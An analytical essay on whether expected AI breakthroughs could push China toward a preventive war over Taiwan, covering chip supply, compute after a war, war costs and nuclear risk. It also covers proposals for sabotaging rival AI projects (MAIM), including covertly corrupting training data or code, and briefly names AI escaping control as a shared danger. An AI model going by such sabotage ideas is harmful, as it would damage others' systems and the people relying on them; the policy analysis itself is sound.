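Forecasts for the next few years do not show a large gap either. In October the IMF published a scenario in which AI investment pays off well and early. In that scenario, China's GDP is 0.7 percent higher by 2029 than in the fund's main forecast, and the world's is 0.6 percent higher, according to 中国证券报's *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026).

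Over ten years, the United States gains more from AI than China does. An IMF paper, *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), bases its estimates on the share of jobs that AI could affect, which is higher in the United States than in China in every broad sector. In its more optimistic case, output rises by 5.4 percent in the United States and by 3.0 to 3.5 percent in emerging markets, according to a summary published by RIETI, a Japanese research institute. If China is near the top of that range, American output rises by about 2 percent relative to China's over the decade. The paper assumes that China has full access to AI technology, so effective export controls would widen the gap.

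All of these forecasts are very uncertain. The IMF paper compares two estimates for the United States that use the same method. Daron Acemoglu assumes that firms will find it profitable to use AI for 4.6 percent of tasks and save 27 percent of the labour cost on each. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel assume 30 percent of tasks and savings of 40 percent. AI would save about 1.2 percent of all labour costs under Acemoglu's assumptions and 12 percent under Aghion and Bunel's. Neither estimate covers AI that can do nearly every job. Kose and Stamm (2026), in a World Bank report, add that much of the disagreement is over whether AI gives productivity a single boost or makes it grow faster permanently, and that few studies cover emerging economies.

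### Whether AI could slow China's decline

If China's workforce shrinks by half a percent a year, automation has to save about one in every 200 hours of work each year to make up for it. China is in a good position to try. In 2024 its factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots, more than the rest of the world combined, while American factories installed about 34,000. A 2025 government plan aims to have AI agents and AI-equipped devices in use across more than 90 percent of the economy by 2030. According to the IMF paper, its job-based measure may miss some of the gains from combining AI with robots, and so understate China's prospects in particular.

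Robots would not solve all of China's economic problems. They would not add to housing demand or pension contributions, and a country with weak consumer demand may struggle to sell what they make. Ji (2026), in *AI has boosted the US economy*, cites an analyst who doubts that AI can make up for China's property slump. Goldman Sachs expects AI industries' contribution to Chinese growth to shrink gradually, according to TechNews' *高盛：AI 產業難支撐中國經濟增速* (2026).

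A Chinese leader who expects automation to offset a shrinking workforce has a reason to wait, and to avoid a war that would cut factories off from foreign chips and customers. China could also lead in industrial use of AI while the United States kept the best models. China's economy might then hold up well even as the country lost ground in cyber operations or submarine detection.

### Slow decline and sudden loss

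A demographic peak and an AI breakthrough would both weaken China relative to the United States, but at very different speeds. Suppose the two economies are equal and the American one grows 2 percent a year faster. In the crude model based on output, the American chance of victory rises from 0.5 to only about 0.62 in 25 years. If war destroys a fifth of the stake, attacking would be rational only if Beijing expected that chance to reach 0.75, even if it did not discount the future. Reaching that level would take about 55 years. A slow decline also gives China time to reform its economy or build more missiles. An AI breakthrough could produce a larger shift in two or three years.

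If Chinese leaders expected both a slow decline and a sudden one caused by AI, the slow decline would add little to the total. Suppose they expect AI to raise the American chance of victory from 0.5 to 0.7 within two years. Slow decline over the same two years would add only about 0.01, leaving the chance well short of the 0.83 required in the earlier example.

Believing that China is peaking could matter more by changing how long Beijing expects the American lead to last. If Beijing expects its economy to recover, it can treat a two-year lead as temporary, but if it expects stagnation, it may doubt that it can afford to catch up. In the earlier example, a lead of about six years was enough to justify an attack. However, Beijing can keep funding AI in a weak economy by cutting other spending, as it has done for its armed forces and chip industry.

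The two beliefs also partly conflict. If AI could soon do most work, the number of Chinese workers would matter much less, and a shrinking population would be a poor reason to expect decline. Chips and electricity would matter more. China is behind in chips but generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. So a leader who took AGI seriously should worry less about births and more about export controls. Leaders under pressure may still hold both beliefs in full, and stagnation at home could make them readier to believe the worst about American AI.

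### Political windows

Events unrelated to growth or AI could also influence Beijing, such as Taiwan's next presidential election, due in January 2028. The governing Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which Beijing regards as separatist, won in 2024 with 40 percent of the vote because the opposition was divided. McKinney thinks that another 60 percent vote against the DPP could encourage Beijing to keep hoping for a peaceful settlement. A clear DPP victory would discourage that hope and make it harder for Chinese leaders to claim that time is on their side.

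The United States elects a president in November 2028, and Trump's term ends the following January. If Beijing thinks Trump is unusually reluctant to fight for Taiwan, the change of president could matter more than years of economic growth. Suppose China would have a 0.9 chance of winning if the United States stayed out and a 0.3 chance if it fought. If Beijing puts the chance of American intervention at 40 percent under Trump and 70 percent under his successor, its own chance of winning falls from 0.66 to 0.48. In the crude model, the slow decline described above would take almost 40 years to lower it as much. But a fall of 0.18 is less than the 0.25 that Powell's condition requires for a permanent shift, and the 2032 election could reverse it.

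Xi's age sets a less definite limit. He was born in 1953, and another five-year term from the 2027 Communist Party congress would keep him in office until 2032, when he will be 79. He is unlikely to be in power in 2049, his target date for national rejuvenation. If he wants to take Taiwan himself, he has a reason to act by the early 2030s however the balance of power changes. But a leader near the end of his career also has a reputation to lose, and he could leave the problem to a successor with a stronger navy.

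Several of these dates fall between 2028 and the early 2030s, when rivals' new weapons arrive and many forecasters expect very powerful AI, so an attack in those years would be hard to attribute to any one cause. Beijing can plan around the political dates more easily than around AI, because it knows when they will come and has long experience judging what they mean.

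## What an attack on Taiwan would achieve

An attack on Taiwan could very probably stop its chip production. But the denial motive also depends on the loss of chips slowing the growth of American compute, and on that slowdown delaying American AI enough to be useful to China. These later steps are much less certain.

### How an attack would stop the chips

A factory prints an AI chip's processors on a silicon disc called a wafer, and a packaging plant then joins them to stacks of fast memory. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's advanced wafers. TSMC's plants in Taiwan do nearly all of the leading-edge work, including the packaging, according to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026).

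Missiles would stop the factories fastest. The machines work to tolerances of a few nanometres, so China could halt them by damaging the buildings, the power supply or the water purification. An invasion would probably stop production even if neither side aimed at the factories, because staff would stay away and foreign suppliers would stop sending parts and chemicals.

A blockade would take longer to stop chip production. Finished chips are light enough to leave by air, but making them takes electricity. Taiwan gets 30 to 40 percent of its electricity from gas, which arrives by ship, and it normally stores less than two weeks' supply. TSMC alone uses about 8 percent of the island's electricity. Epoch AI expects that in a severe shortage the government would cut other businesses' power before TSMC's, so a partial blockade might badly harm the rest of the economy before it stopped chip production.

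### Supply outside Taiwan

The main alternative is TSMC's site in Arizona. In July 2026 its first plant was making 4-nanometre chips (a smaller number means a newer generation). TSMC planned to start installing equipment in the second plant in late 2026 and in the third in September 2027 (Monica Chen, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, 2026). In July 2026 TSMC also raised its planned American investment to $265 billion, for 12 fabrication and packaging plants in all (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment*, 2026).

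Washington wants American plants to meet 40 percent of the country's demand for advanced chips by the end of Trump's term. Taiwan calls this impossible, the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* notes. Taiwan's economy minister says that TSMC is building or planning 16 plants in Taiwan and that the United States will never match that number (TechNews' *經長：台積電在台灣將建 16 座廠，美國怎麼蓋都達不到* (2026)). The research firm IDC forecasts that American capacity for making chips to order will grow 8.4 percent a year from 2025 to 2029, SemiMedia reports. That is 38 percent over four years, from a small base.

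Even one Arizona plant could matter a great deal in a war, because AI chips require relatively few wafers. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12 percent of the world's advanced wafers in 2025, or roughly 400,000. TSMC originally planned for the first Arizona plant to produce 20,000 wafers a month. If the US government reserved all of them for AI, a year's output would cover about 60 percent of what those designers used in 2025. But demand has grown since then, and some of the newest AI chips need a 3-nanometre process.

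Packaging is a bigger obstacle. The same four designers took more than 90 percent of the world's capacity for the type of packaging that AI chips need. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick pointed out in 2025 that even chips made in Arizona would have to go back to Taiwan for this step until TSMC could package them in the United States. *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona* (Joseph Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC and the American company Amkor signed a ten-year agreement in June 2026 to expand packaging in Arizona. Packaging capacity can grow quickly. TSMC's grew from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later, though TSMC had its own engineers and suppliers close by.

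Samsung also makes leading-edge processors, and Intel is trying to win more outside customers, as *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes. But engineers would have to rework a chip designed for TSMC before either company could make it, which can take a year or more. Estimates of the total recovery time vary widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that the world's microprocessor output would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

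### What American companies would still have

An attack on Taiwan would stop new chips from arriving but leave existing American data centres running. AI chips generally last several years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, so the installed stock would shrink only slowly.

Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same number of operations per second. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of them were running. The total had tripled in a year, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026. Five American companies owned 71 percent of the total, according to a separate Epoch AI calculation.

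Suppose the total triples again, to 48 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2026, and buyers are waiting to install another 12 million. If American companies own 70 percent of both, they have about 34 million running and 8 million waiting to be installed. Suppose also that without a war, the number they have running would triple in 2027 and double in 2028.

If China attacks on January 1, 2027, and Taiwan's output stops completely, plants elsewhere would supply American companies with 7 million a year, about a tenth of what those companies would otherwise have added in 2027.

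| American compute running (millions of H100-equivalents) | No war | War from January 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2026 | 34 | 34 |
| End of 2027 | 102 | 49 |
| End of 2028 | 204 | 56 |

After a year of war, American companies would have about half as much compute as they would have had in peacetime, but 44 percent more than when the war began. They would be eight months behind, since in peacetime they would have had the same amount, 49 million units of compute, by the end of April 2027. By the end of 2028 they would be about a year and a half behind.

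The leading laboratories might lose less time than this. At the end of 2025, the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the compute running worldwide. Much of the rest ran cloud services, the systems that choose advertisements, and the like. OpenAI and Anthropic had 15 to 20 percent between them, and OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year. If the two companies now have a fifth of the world total, or about 10 million, they would need 40 million to quadruple it, which is less than the 49 million in the table. By taking most of the country's AI compute from its other users, Washington could in principle keep both laboratories growing at their usual rate for another year.

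### How far AI could progress without new chips

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures AI progress by the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. This length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In the paper's model, better algorithms come from experiments, and the number of experiments depends on compute. If compute grows half as fast, task length also grows half as fast.

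In the example above, American compute grows by 44 percent in the first year of war instead of tripling. On a logarithmic scale this is a third of the usual rate, so the length of tasks AI can complete would double every 21 months. In the second year the doubling time would be almost five years.

Progress might not slow that much at first. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms have had the same effect as multiplying compute by about 3.5 each year. If that continued with no new chips, AI would still progress at a little over half its normal speed. In their model, these gains fade because experiments need more and more compute, but Whitfill and colleagues deliberately leave out the possibility that AI researchers could make up for the shortage.

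*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) includes that possibility. Its model covers the period from when AI can automate coding to when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The pace of progress is the productivity of the current AI systems multiplied by the square root of research compute, so quadrupling compute doubles the pace. Productivity rises tenfold over this period. If compute doubles every six months, the first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half about three.

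If compute stopped growing at the start, the same equations would give a total of about 31 months instead of 18. If it stopped growing at the halfway point, the delay would be only about a week. An early attack could therefore delay the United States by a year or more, while one after AI was doing most of the research might hardly delay it.

### What China would lose

China depends on foreign chips too. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, which would be about a third of its compute. A war would probably end the smuggling, the legal purchases of Nvidia chips and the renting of compute abroad. In the last quarter of 2025, Huawei shipped 132,000 H100-equivalents, about 3 percent of the total for the five main designers, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Chinese chip factories also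 use foreign machines, and an embargo would cut off their spare parts.

Hendrycks and colleagues still expect an invasion to damage Western AI much more than Chinese AI, and think it could give China a decisive advantage. They are right that American companies would lose far more new chips than Chinese companies would, but they give little weight to the chips American companies already have.

Suppose China's compute also triples in 2026, to about 6 million H100-equivalents, and China then makes 1 million more in 2027 and doubles its output every year. If American companies get 7 million a year from outside Taiwan, they will have about seven times as much compute as China at the end of 2027 and six times as much at the end of 2028. They would have started the war with a little under six times as much, so their relative lead would stay roughly the same for the first two years. Even if American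 companies got no new chips beyond those they had already bought, China would need just over five years to catch up. If an embargo crippled Huawei's production, the American lead would grow.

Others expect China to do better. A commenter on the forum post *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* suggests that China could end up with about as much compute as the United States by cutting off Taiwan's chips. Another forum post, *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, simulates an invasion in November 2026. In one version, a Chinese developer has done as much total computing as its American rival by late 2028. But the code reduces only the American company's chip supply, while the Chinese company's compute keeps growing about fivefold a year.

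A frozen gap in compute could still help China catch up. Chinese laboratories are currently seven to nine months behind the American ones, and if American progress slowed sharply, they would have time to repeat the Americans' work. They would have to do this without distilling American models, because American companies would presumably cut off Chinese users.

### Whether the factories are a shield or a target

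Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think Beijing could see American dependence on Taiwan as a window of opportunity that shrinks as TSMC's foreign plants become able to work on their own.

The opposite view is that the factories still deter China. Taiwan made nearly two-thirds of the world's chips in 2025, DW reports. Many of these are ordinary chips, used in products such as cars and appliances, that the export controls on AI do not cover. If China attacked, its manufacturers would lose them along with everyone else. The factories also give the United States a strong reason to fight for the island. As American AI depends more on Taiwan, an attack could achieve more, but Washington also becomes more likely to respond with force.

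Moving production to Arizona weakens the denial motive, but it could strengthen the seizure motive by giving Washington less reason to defend Taiwan. According to the Stimson Center, pressure to move production has already reduced Taiwanese trust in the United States and raised doubts about the silicon shield.

Beijing might also gain more by leaving Taiwan's chip factories intact than by destroying them. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that China could impose a blockade or take some outlying islands, then demand looser export controls or access to TSMC's technology. China would have nothing to offer in return if the factories had already been destroyed.

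### Why timing matters

If AGI is one year away, an attack would probably come too late to stop the United States from getting it. The two leading laboratories could quadruple their compute by drawing on the existing American stock of chips, and AI might already be doing so much of the research that a chip shortage would matter little.

If AGI is two years away and the laboratories need their usual growth to reach it, they would need 16 times as much compute as they have now, or about 160 million H100-equivalents. That is almost three times the American wartime total for the end of 2028. In a case like this, losing Taiwan could cause a long delay.

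If AGI is ten years away, the United States would have time to replace Taiwan's chip plants. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. Rebuilding without Taiwan's engineers and suppliers would be harder, but Washington would spend far more on it after a war. The chip shortage caused by an attack might therefore end too early to affect the race to AGI.

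The denial motive therefore makes the most sense if Beijing expects AGI in roughly two to six years and thinks compute will limit progress until then. Even then, China would have to use the delay better than the United States did. If both countries slowed down equally, the United States would still reach AGI first, and would do so during a war with China or soon after one. War could also speed up the US military's use of AI, because Congress would fund weapons it had not funded in peacetime and the armed forces would skip many of their usual procedures.

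### Whether a conquest would last

For the seizure motive, the important question is whether China could keep Taiwan after the United States became stronger, as Powell's model assumes.

Let k be the chance that China keeps Taiwan permanently once it has conquered it, and p_T the American chance of defeating an invasion after the shift in power. For a patient China, with the same numbers as before, the earlier condition for a conquest that might not last becomes

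k > 2.5 − 2p_T.

| American chance of defeating a later invasion | China attacks only if its chance of keeping Taiwan is above |
| --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 90% |
| 0.9 | 70% |
| 1.0 | 50% |

If the United States could retake Taiwan as easily as it could defend it, k would be 1 − p_T, and the condition would fail in every row. In the middle row, China would need a 70 percent chance of keeping the island but would have only 10 percent. So a preventive conquest is rational only if holding Taiwan is much easier than taking it.

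Retaking Taiwan would probably be harder than defending it. American troops would have to land under fire from Chinese missiles, and the cheap drones that could stop a Chinese fleet would work just as well against an American one. China's threats to use nuclear weapons would also be more believable if its army already held the island. American voters who would support defending a democracy might not support invading an occupied island with 23 million civilians on it.

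A Chinese garrison on Taiwan would depend on supplies from across the strait. If American forces could reliably sink an invasion fleet, they could probably sink supply ships too. But Taiwan imports most of its food and nearly all of its fuel, so a blockade meant to free the island would also starve its population.

These obstacles matter much less if the United States has a decisive strategic advantage, because it could make China withdraw without landing troops on Taiwan. Powell's assumption is therefore reasonable if the American lead is limited to sea power, but poor if the lead is overwhelming.

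Countries that seize territory sometimes keep it and sometimes lose it. British forces retook the Falkland Islands from Argentina ten weeks after losing them in 1982, and an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, within seven months of the invasion, but neither Argentina nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. Russia has held Crimea since 2014 despite extensive American military aid to Ukraine. The Soviet Union annexed the Baltic states in 1940, and the United States never recognised the annexation. The Baltic states regained their independence in 1991 without a war between the great powers, because the Soviet government was collapsing.

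Losing Taiwan again after 50 years would hardly affect Beijing's decision. With an annual discount factor of δ = 0.95, holding the island for 50 years is worth 92 percent as much as holding it forever, while ten years is worth only 40 percent. But if American power rose as quickly as Beijing feared, the United States would be strongest relative to China within a few years of the conquest, when losing the island would hurt Beijing the most.

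## What war would cost and what Beijing could do instead

Most of the examples so far assume that a war would destroy a fifth of everything in dispute (d = 0.2), and their results depend heavily on that figure. Published estimates of the cost of a war suggest that 0.2 is on the low side, unless Chinese leaders put an extremely high value on what they would be fighting for.

### Losses in war games

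The best-known public war game of an invasion comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. For *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham had players fight a 2026 invasion 24 times, varying assumptions such as how soon the United States joined in. In most runs China landed troops but failed to take the island, though it won when Taiwan fought alone. China typically lost about 10,000 soldiers, 155 aircraft and 138 major ships in a few weeks, while the United States had about 3,200 dead and usually lost two aircraft carriers.

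Shortly before he became US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth said that the United States loses to China in every war game the Pentagon runs. Those games are classified, so outsiders cannot compare their assumptions with those of CSIS. The German Marshall Fund's *A Failed Chinese Invasion of Taiwan Would Be Disastrous for Xi Jinping* points out that designers often set out to stress American and allied forces to the limit, so a loss in a war game is also weaker evidence than it sounds.

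Few studies look at what defeat would do to China. In *If China Attacks Taiwan*, Greitens, Cooper and colleagues (2025) examine a war of several months in which the PLA lands, runs short of supplies and withdraws after losing roughly 100,000 people. That figure is part of the scenario they were given, not a forecast.

### Economic losses

Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cut world output by 9.6 percent in the first year, or about $10.6 trillion. China would lose 11 percent of its GDP, the United States 6.6 percent and Taiwan 40 percent.

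The estimate combines three kinds of damage. Factories outside China that make advanced electronics lose three-quarters of their output for lack of chips. Trade between the United States and China stops, and American allies put 50 percent tariffs on Chinese goods. Financial markets suffer a shock about as large as the one after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. China has more domestic chip production than most countries, but it loses more than the United States overall because it depends more on trade. Exports make up 20 percent of Chinese GDP and support about 13 percent of jobs, according to Greitens and colleagues, and China also has $3.1 trillion of assets abroad that other governments could freeze or seize.

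Bloomberg Economics assumes that the fighting stays in the region, that neither country strikes the other's homeland and that nobody uses nuclear weapons. It also leaves out a Chinese ban on exports of critical minerals, which would hurt the United States.

### What range of d this suggests

China's economy produces about $20 trillion a year and the American economy a little over $30 trillion, so the two countries would together lose roughly $4 trillion in the first year. To calculate d from this loss, we also need a value for the stake. With δ = 0.95, a benefit that lasts forever is worth 20 times its annual value. The table shows d for several values of the stake, both if the damage ends after a year and if it totals three times the first year's loss.

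| Annual value of the stake | Total value | d if war costs $4 trillion | d if war costs $12 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0.5 trillion | $10 trillion | 0.4 | more than 1 |
| $1 trillion | $20 trillion | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| $2 trillion | $40 trillion | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| $4 trillion | $80 trillion | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Taiwan's economy produces around $1 trillion a year. If the stake is worth that much and the world economy recovers within a year, d = 0.2 is about right. If recovery is slow, d = 0.2 requires a stake worth about $3 trillion a year. That is hard to justify for the island alone, but less so if Chinese leaders think they are fighting for their own political survival. A plausible range for d therefore runs from about 0.1 to well above 0.5.

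The conversion is very rough. Beijing does not value Taiwan in dollars, and GDP leaves out deaths and most of the lost weapons. The model also adds both countries' losses together, but Beijing might not mind American losses or might even count them as a gain. Leaders also base their decisions on the losses they expect, which may be far smaller than the real ones.

### Nuclear war and the Party's rule

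CSIS and the MIT Wargaming Lab later ran a game 15 times in which the players also had nuclear weapons. The pressure to use them was greatest when a Chinese invasion was close to failing and the Chinese players feared for the Communist Party's rule. A few games ended in general nuclear war.

Even a small chance of nuclear war greatly raises the shift in power needed to make an attack rational. Suppose a conventional war would destroy 0.2 of the stake and a nuclear war 0.95. If the chance of nuclear war is 10 percent, the expected share destroyed, d, is 0.275, and the shift needed to satisfy Powell's condition for a patient state rises from 0.25 to 0.38. If the chance is about 18 percent, no shift would be large enough for a state that starts with even odds of winning.

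Bloomberg Economics says a failed invasion could be catastrophic for the Communist Party, which has staked its legitimacy on unification. The record of other defeated governments is mixed. Argentina's military rulers lost power soon after losing the Falklands in 1982, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power for 12 years after his army was driven out of Kuwait. Suppose we subtract an extra 0.2 from the value of defeat to Chinese leaders, on top of the damage to the country. At even odds, fighting now is then worth 0.3 to them instead of 0.4, and they would prefer war only if the American chance of victory were about to rise to at least 0.88, instead of 0.75.

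The risk to the regime can also give leaders a reason to fight. Once a war has started, leaders who expect to fall if they lose have little reason to stop. They might also think that losing Taiwan without a fight would be just as dangerous for them. Greitens and colleagues think Xi would probably act if Taiwan moved towards permanent separation with American support, even if he expected heavy casualties.

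### Is China ready, and does it plan to attack?

China has the world's largest navy, three aircraft carriers and thousands of missiles within range of Taiwan. Bloomberg Economics judges that China could probably overwhelm Taiwan if Taiwan fought alone, but that American intervention could deny China victory. *China's Use of Force on Taiwan* (Wuthnow, 2026) reports that the Pentagon thinks China can already carry out a blockade or a punitive missile strike. In December 2025 the Pentagon reported that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027.

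The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, and Xi has removed much of its leadership. The Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, had seven members in 2022. After the January 2026 investigation of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff, only Xi and the official in charge of discipline were left. The purges began in the force that runs China's missiles, and Bloomberg reported in 2024 that American intelligence had found missiles filled with water instead of fuel. An invasion requires the army, navy, air force and missile force to work closely together, and new commanders would need time to practise that. The purges might eventually make the PLA more capable, if honest officers replace corrupt ones. They might also leave Xi with fewer people willing to tell him that an attack would fail.

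In their annual threat assessment of March 2026, US intelligence agencies judged that Chinese leaders did not then plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and had no fixed timetable for unification. This is consistent with the Pentagon's report, since a government can want its forces ready by a certain date without intending to use them. But the judgement is about current plans, which could change if Beijing's view of AI suddenly changed.

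### How low-level conflict can prevent a war

A preventive war is rational only if it is better than every other response to the rival's growth. In a 2021 article, the political scientist Peter Schram studied one alternative he calls "hassling", which means using low-level conflict to slow a rival's rise. According to Liu and Wen's summary of his result in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021), a declining state can solve the commitment problem by hassling, without a full war.

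In the earlier example, a patient China attacks if it expects the American chance of victory to rise from 0.5 to 0.8, but prefers peace if it expects a rise only to 0.7. If sabotage can hold the rise to 0.7, peace is worth up to 0.44 a year to China, against 0.40 from fighting. As long as sabotage and any retaliation reduce China's payoff by less than 0.04 a year, China does better by hassling the United States than by fighting. The United States can still get at least 0.56 a year, compared with 0.40 from an immediate war, so it has reason to tolerate the hassling. Both countries would be better off without it, but the American promise that would make it unnecessary is not credible.

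Sabotage could also help just by slowing the shift. In the earlier example of a three-year rise to 0.9, Krainin's condition no longer holds once the rise takes just under three years and seven months, so a delay of about seven months would be enough if the sabotage itself had very little downside for China.

Liu and Wen describe a related kind of costly peace. In their model of trade wars, the rising state deliberately keeps some trade barriers in place. Unlike hassling, the barriers don't alter the shift in power, but they shrink the market a victor would capture, so the declining state has less reason to fight over it.

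The best-known real example of hassling is Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It probably delayed Iran's nuclear program by a year or so at most. It did not lead to a war at the time, but the two countries bombed Iran fifteen years later.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues base MAIM, their proposal for deterring bids for AI dominance, on much the same idea. Sabotage would start with covert operations to spoil training runs and could go as far as physical attacks on data centres. They think this kind of deterrence already roughly exists, because data centres are large and fragile and any great power would try to stop a rival from gaining the means to dominate it. To make deterrence more stable, they want governments to agree which projects would provoke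 sabotage, set out an escalation ladder and keep data centres away from cities.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) published the first detailed criticism at RAND, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They argue that the threat is not credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They add that the threat gives a state little reason to stop, since it loses about as much by halting its AI project as by having a rival destroy it. They also argue that because neither side could tell when the critical moment had come, each would watch the other with near-paranoia, ready to strike on ambiguous evidence. Mazarr repeats the main points in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

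In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, its source is usually clear, and retaliation is almost certain to follow and do terrible damage. AI progress has no equivalent moment, because the United States could move towards superintelligence in many small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. Sabotage might fail, or the victim might rebuild elsewhere. The threat of American retaliation could also deter sabotage, because the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

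Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered both groups in AI Frontiers. They say that MAIM does not depend on retaliation or on knowing who the attacker was, because states would sabotage a dangerous project before it succeeded. Their red line is AI systems carrying out AI research entirely by themselves. Most projections have this stage taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They argue that vague red lines can work too. Nobody has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although Washington has never said exactly how it would respond. They think the danger of striking on poor evidence comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM.

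This last reply is fair, but it does not show that MAIM would reduce the danger. RAND's point about halting is partly right. Under the condition in Debs and Monteiro's model, sabotage that removes only the military gain adds nothing to H, the extra harm that deters the investment. But destroying a data centre also destroys the commercial income it would have earned, so an American company would lose more from an attack than from stopping a single military project. The objection about small steps is harder to answer, because if AI does 80 percent of the research one year and 90 percent the next, Beijing would have to decide which of the two crossed the line.

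Oscar Delaney later assigned probabilities to the argument in his review for IAPS. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to disempower it. If it does, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will try sabotage that can delay the United States by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that Washington will back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 percent chance of a significant slowdown. The chance that China tries such sabotage is higher, at about 42 percent, because it includes a 17 percent chance that Washington does not back down. The estimates are his personal judgement. He also thinks attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if fighting over Taiwan had already begun.

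### Root's models

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race to AGI as a game between the United States and China. The first version is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Root finds that mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but that in equilibrium each country sabotages the other.

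Suppose, using made-up payoffs, that each country gets 3 points if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do. If only one does, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, a country gets 1 more point by sabotaging (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both do it and get 1 each instead of 3.

Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of striking first, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might provide. Each makes the competition worse. The effect of repeated play is a little surprising, because it usually makes cooperation easier by letting players punish cheating in later rounds. But a breakthrough that might end the game early would weaken the threat of punishment. Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes dangers that both countries share, such as misuse or AI that escapes control.

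The basic result depends on sabotage doing little harm to the country that carries it out. In the made-up example, suppose a country's own sabotage might also start a war in which it would lose 10. If the chance of war is above 10 percent, the country does better to leave its rival alone, whatever the rival does. So Beijing's choice depends largely on how much sabotage it could carry out without starting a war.

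### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

In early March 2026 Iranian drones hit several Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, the first large test of what such attacks can do. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the drones damaged the buildings and cut the power, and that water from firefighting did further damage. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. In July they claimed to have hit its main Bahrain site again, this time with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reports that Amazon's centres in both countries were still offline in mid-September. By then Amazon had given up on recovering the data stored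 only in one of its three UAE zones.

These attacks support Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that cheap weapons can put a large data centre out of action for months. But they do not show that a rival could slow American AI in this way. Most customers moved their work to other regions, and Amazon still planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure. The sites were also within easy range of a country already at war with the United States. Most American AI compute is in the United States, and China would need long-range missiles, agents on the ground or a cyberattack to attack it there.

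A cyberattack is the most likely of these. American agencies said in 2024 that a Chinese hacking group they call Volt Typhoon had spent years inside the networks of American power, water and transport companies, apparently preparing to disrupt them in a crisis. Cutting a data centre's power would interrupt a training run, but developers save their progress regularly, so one interruption might delay the run by only days. Corrupting the training data or code without anyone noticing could delay it far longer.

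Washington could make sabotage harder. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose deterring conflict over AI by making the systems that AI depends on more resilient. But the theory of hassling suggests that a rival that can no longer slow American AI through limited measures such as sabotage may consider drastic ones more seriously. Hendrycks and Khoja make a similar point about Russia, which they think might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. China's drastic option would be to attack Taiwan's chip supply. Resilience is still likely to help if it also makes Beijing doubt that losing Taiwan's chips would slow American AI for long.

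### Closing the gap instead of slowing the leader

Beijing can also try to speed up its own progress, which has the same effect on the balance of power and carries much less risk of war. In 2024 it set up a third national chip fund, worth 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion). The first-year loss in Bloomberg's war scenario is more than 40 times that amount. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype of the type of machine that prints the smallest chip features, which is sold only by the Dutch company ASML. The government wants the prototype to make working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. It would be too late to help if AI shifted the balance of power before then.

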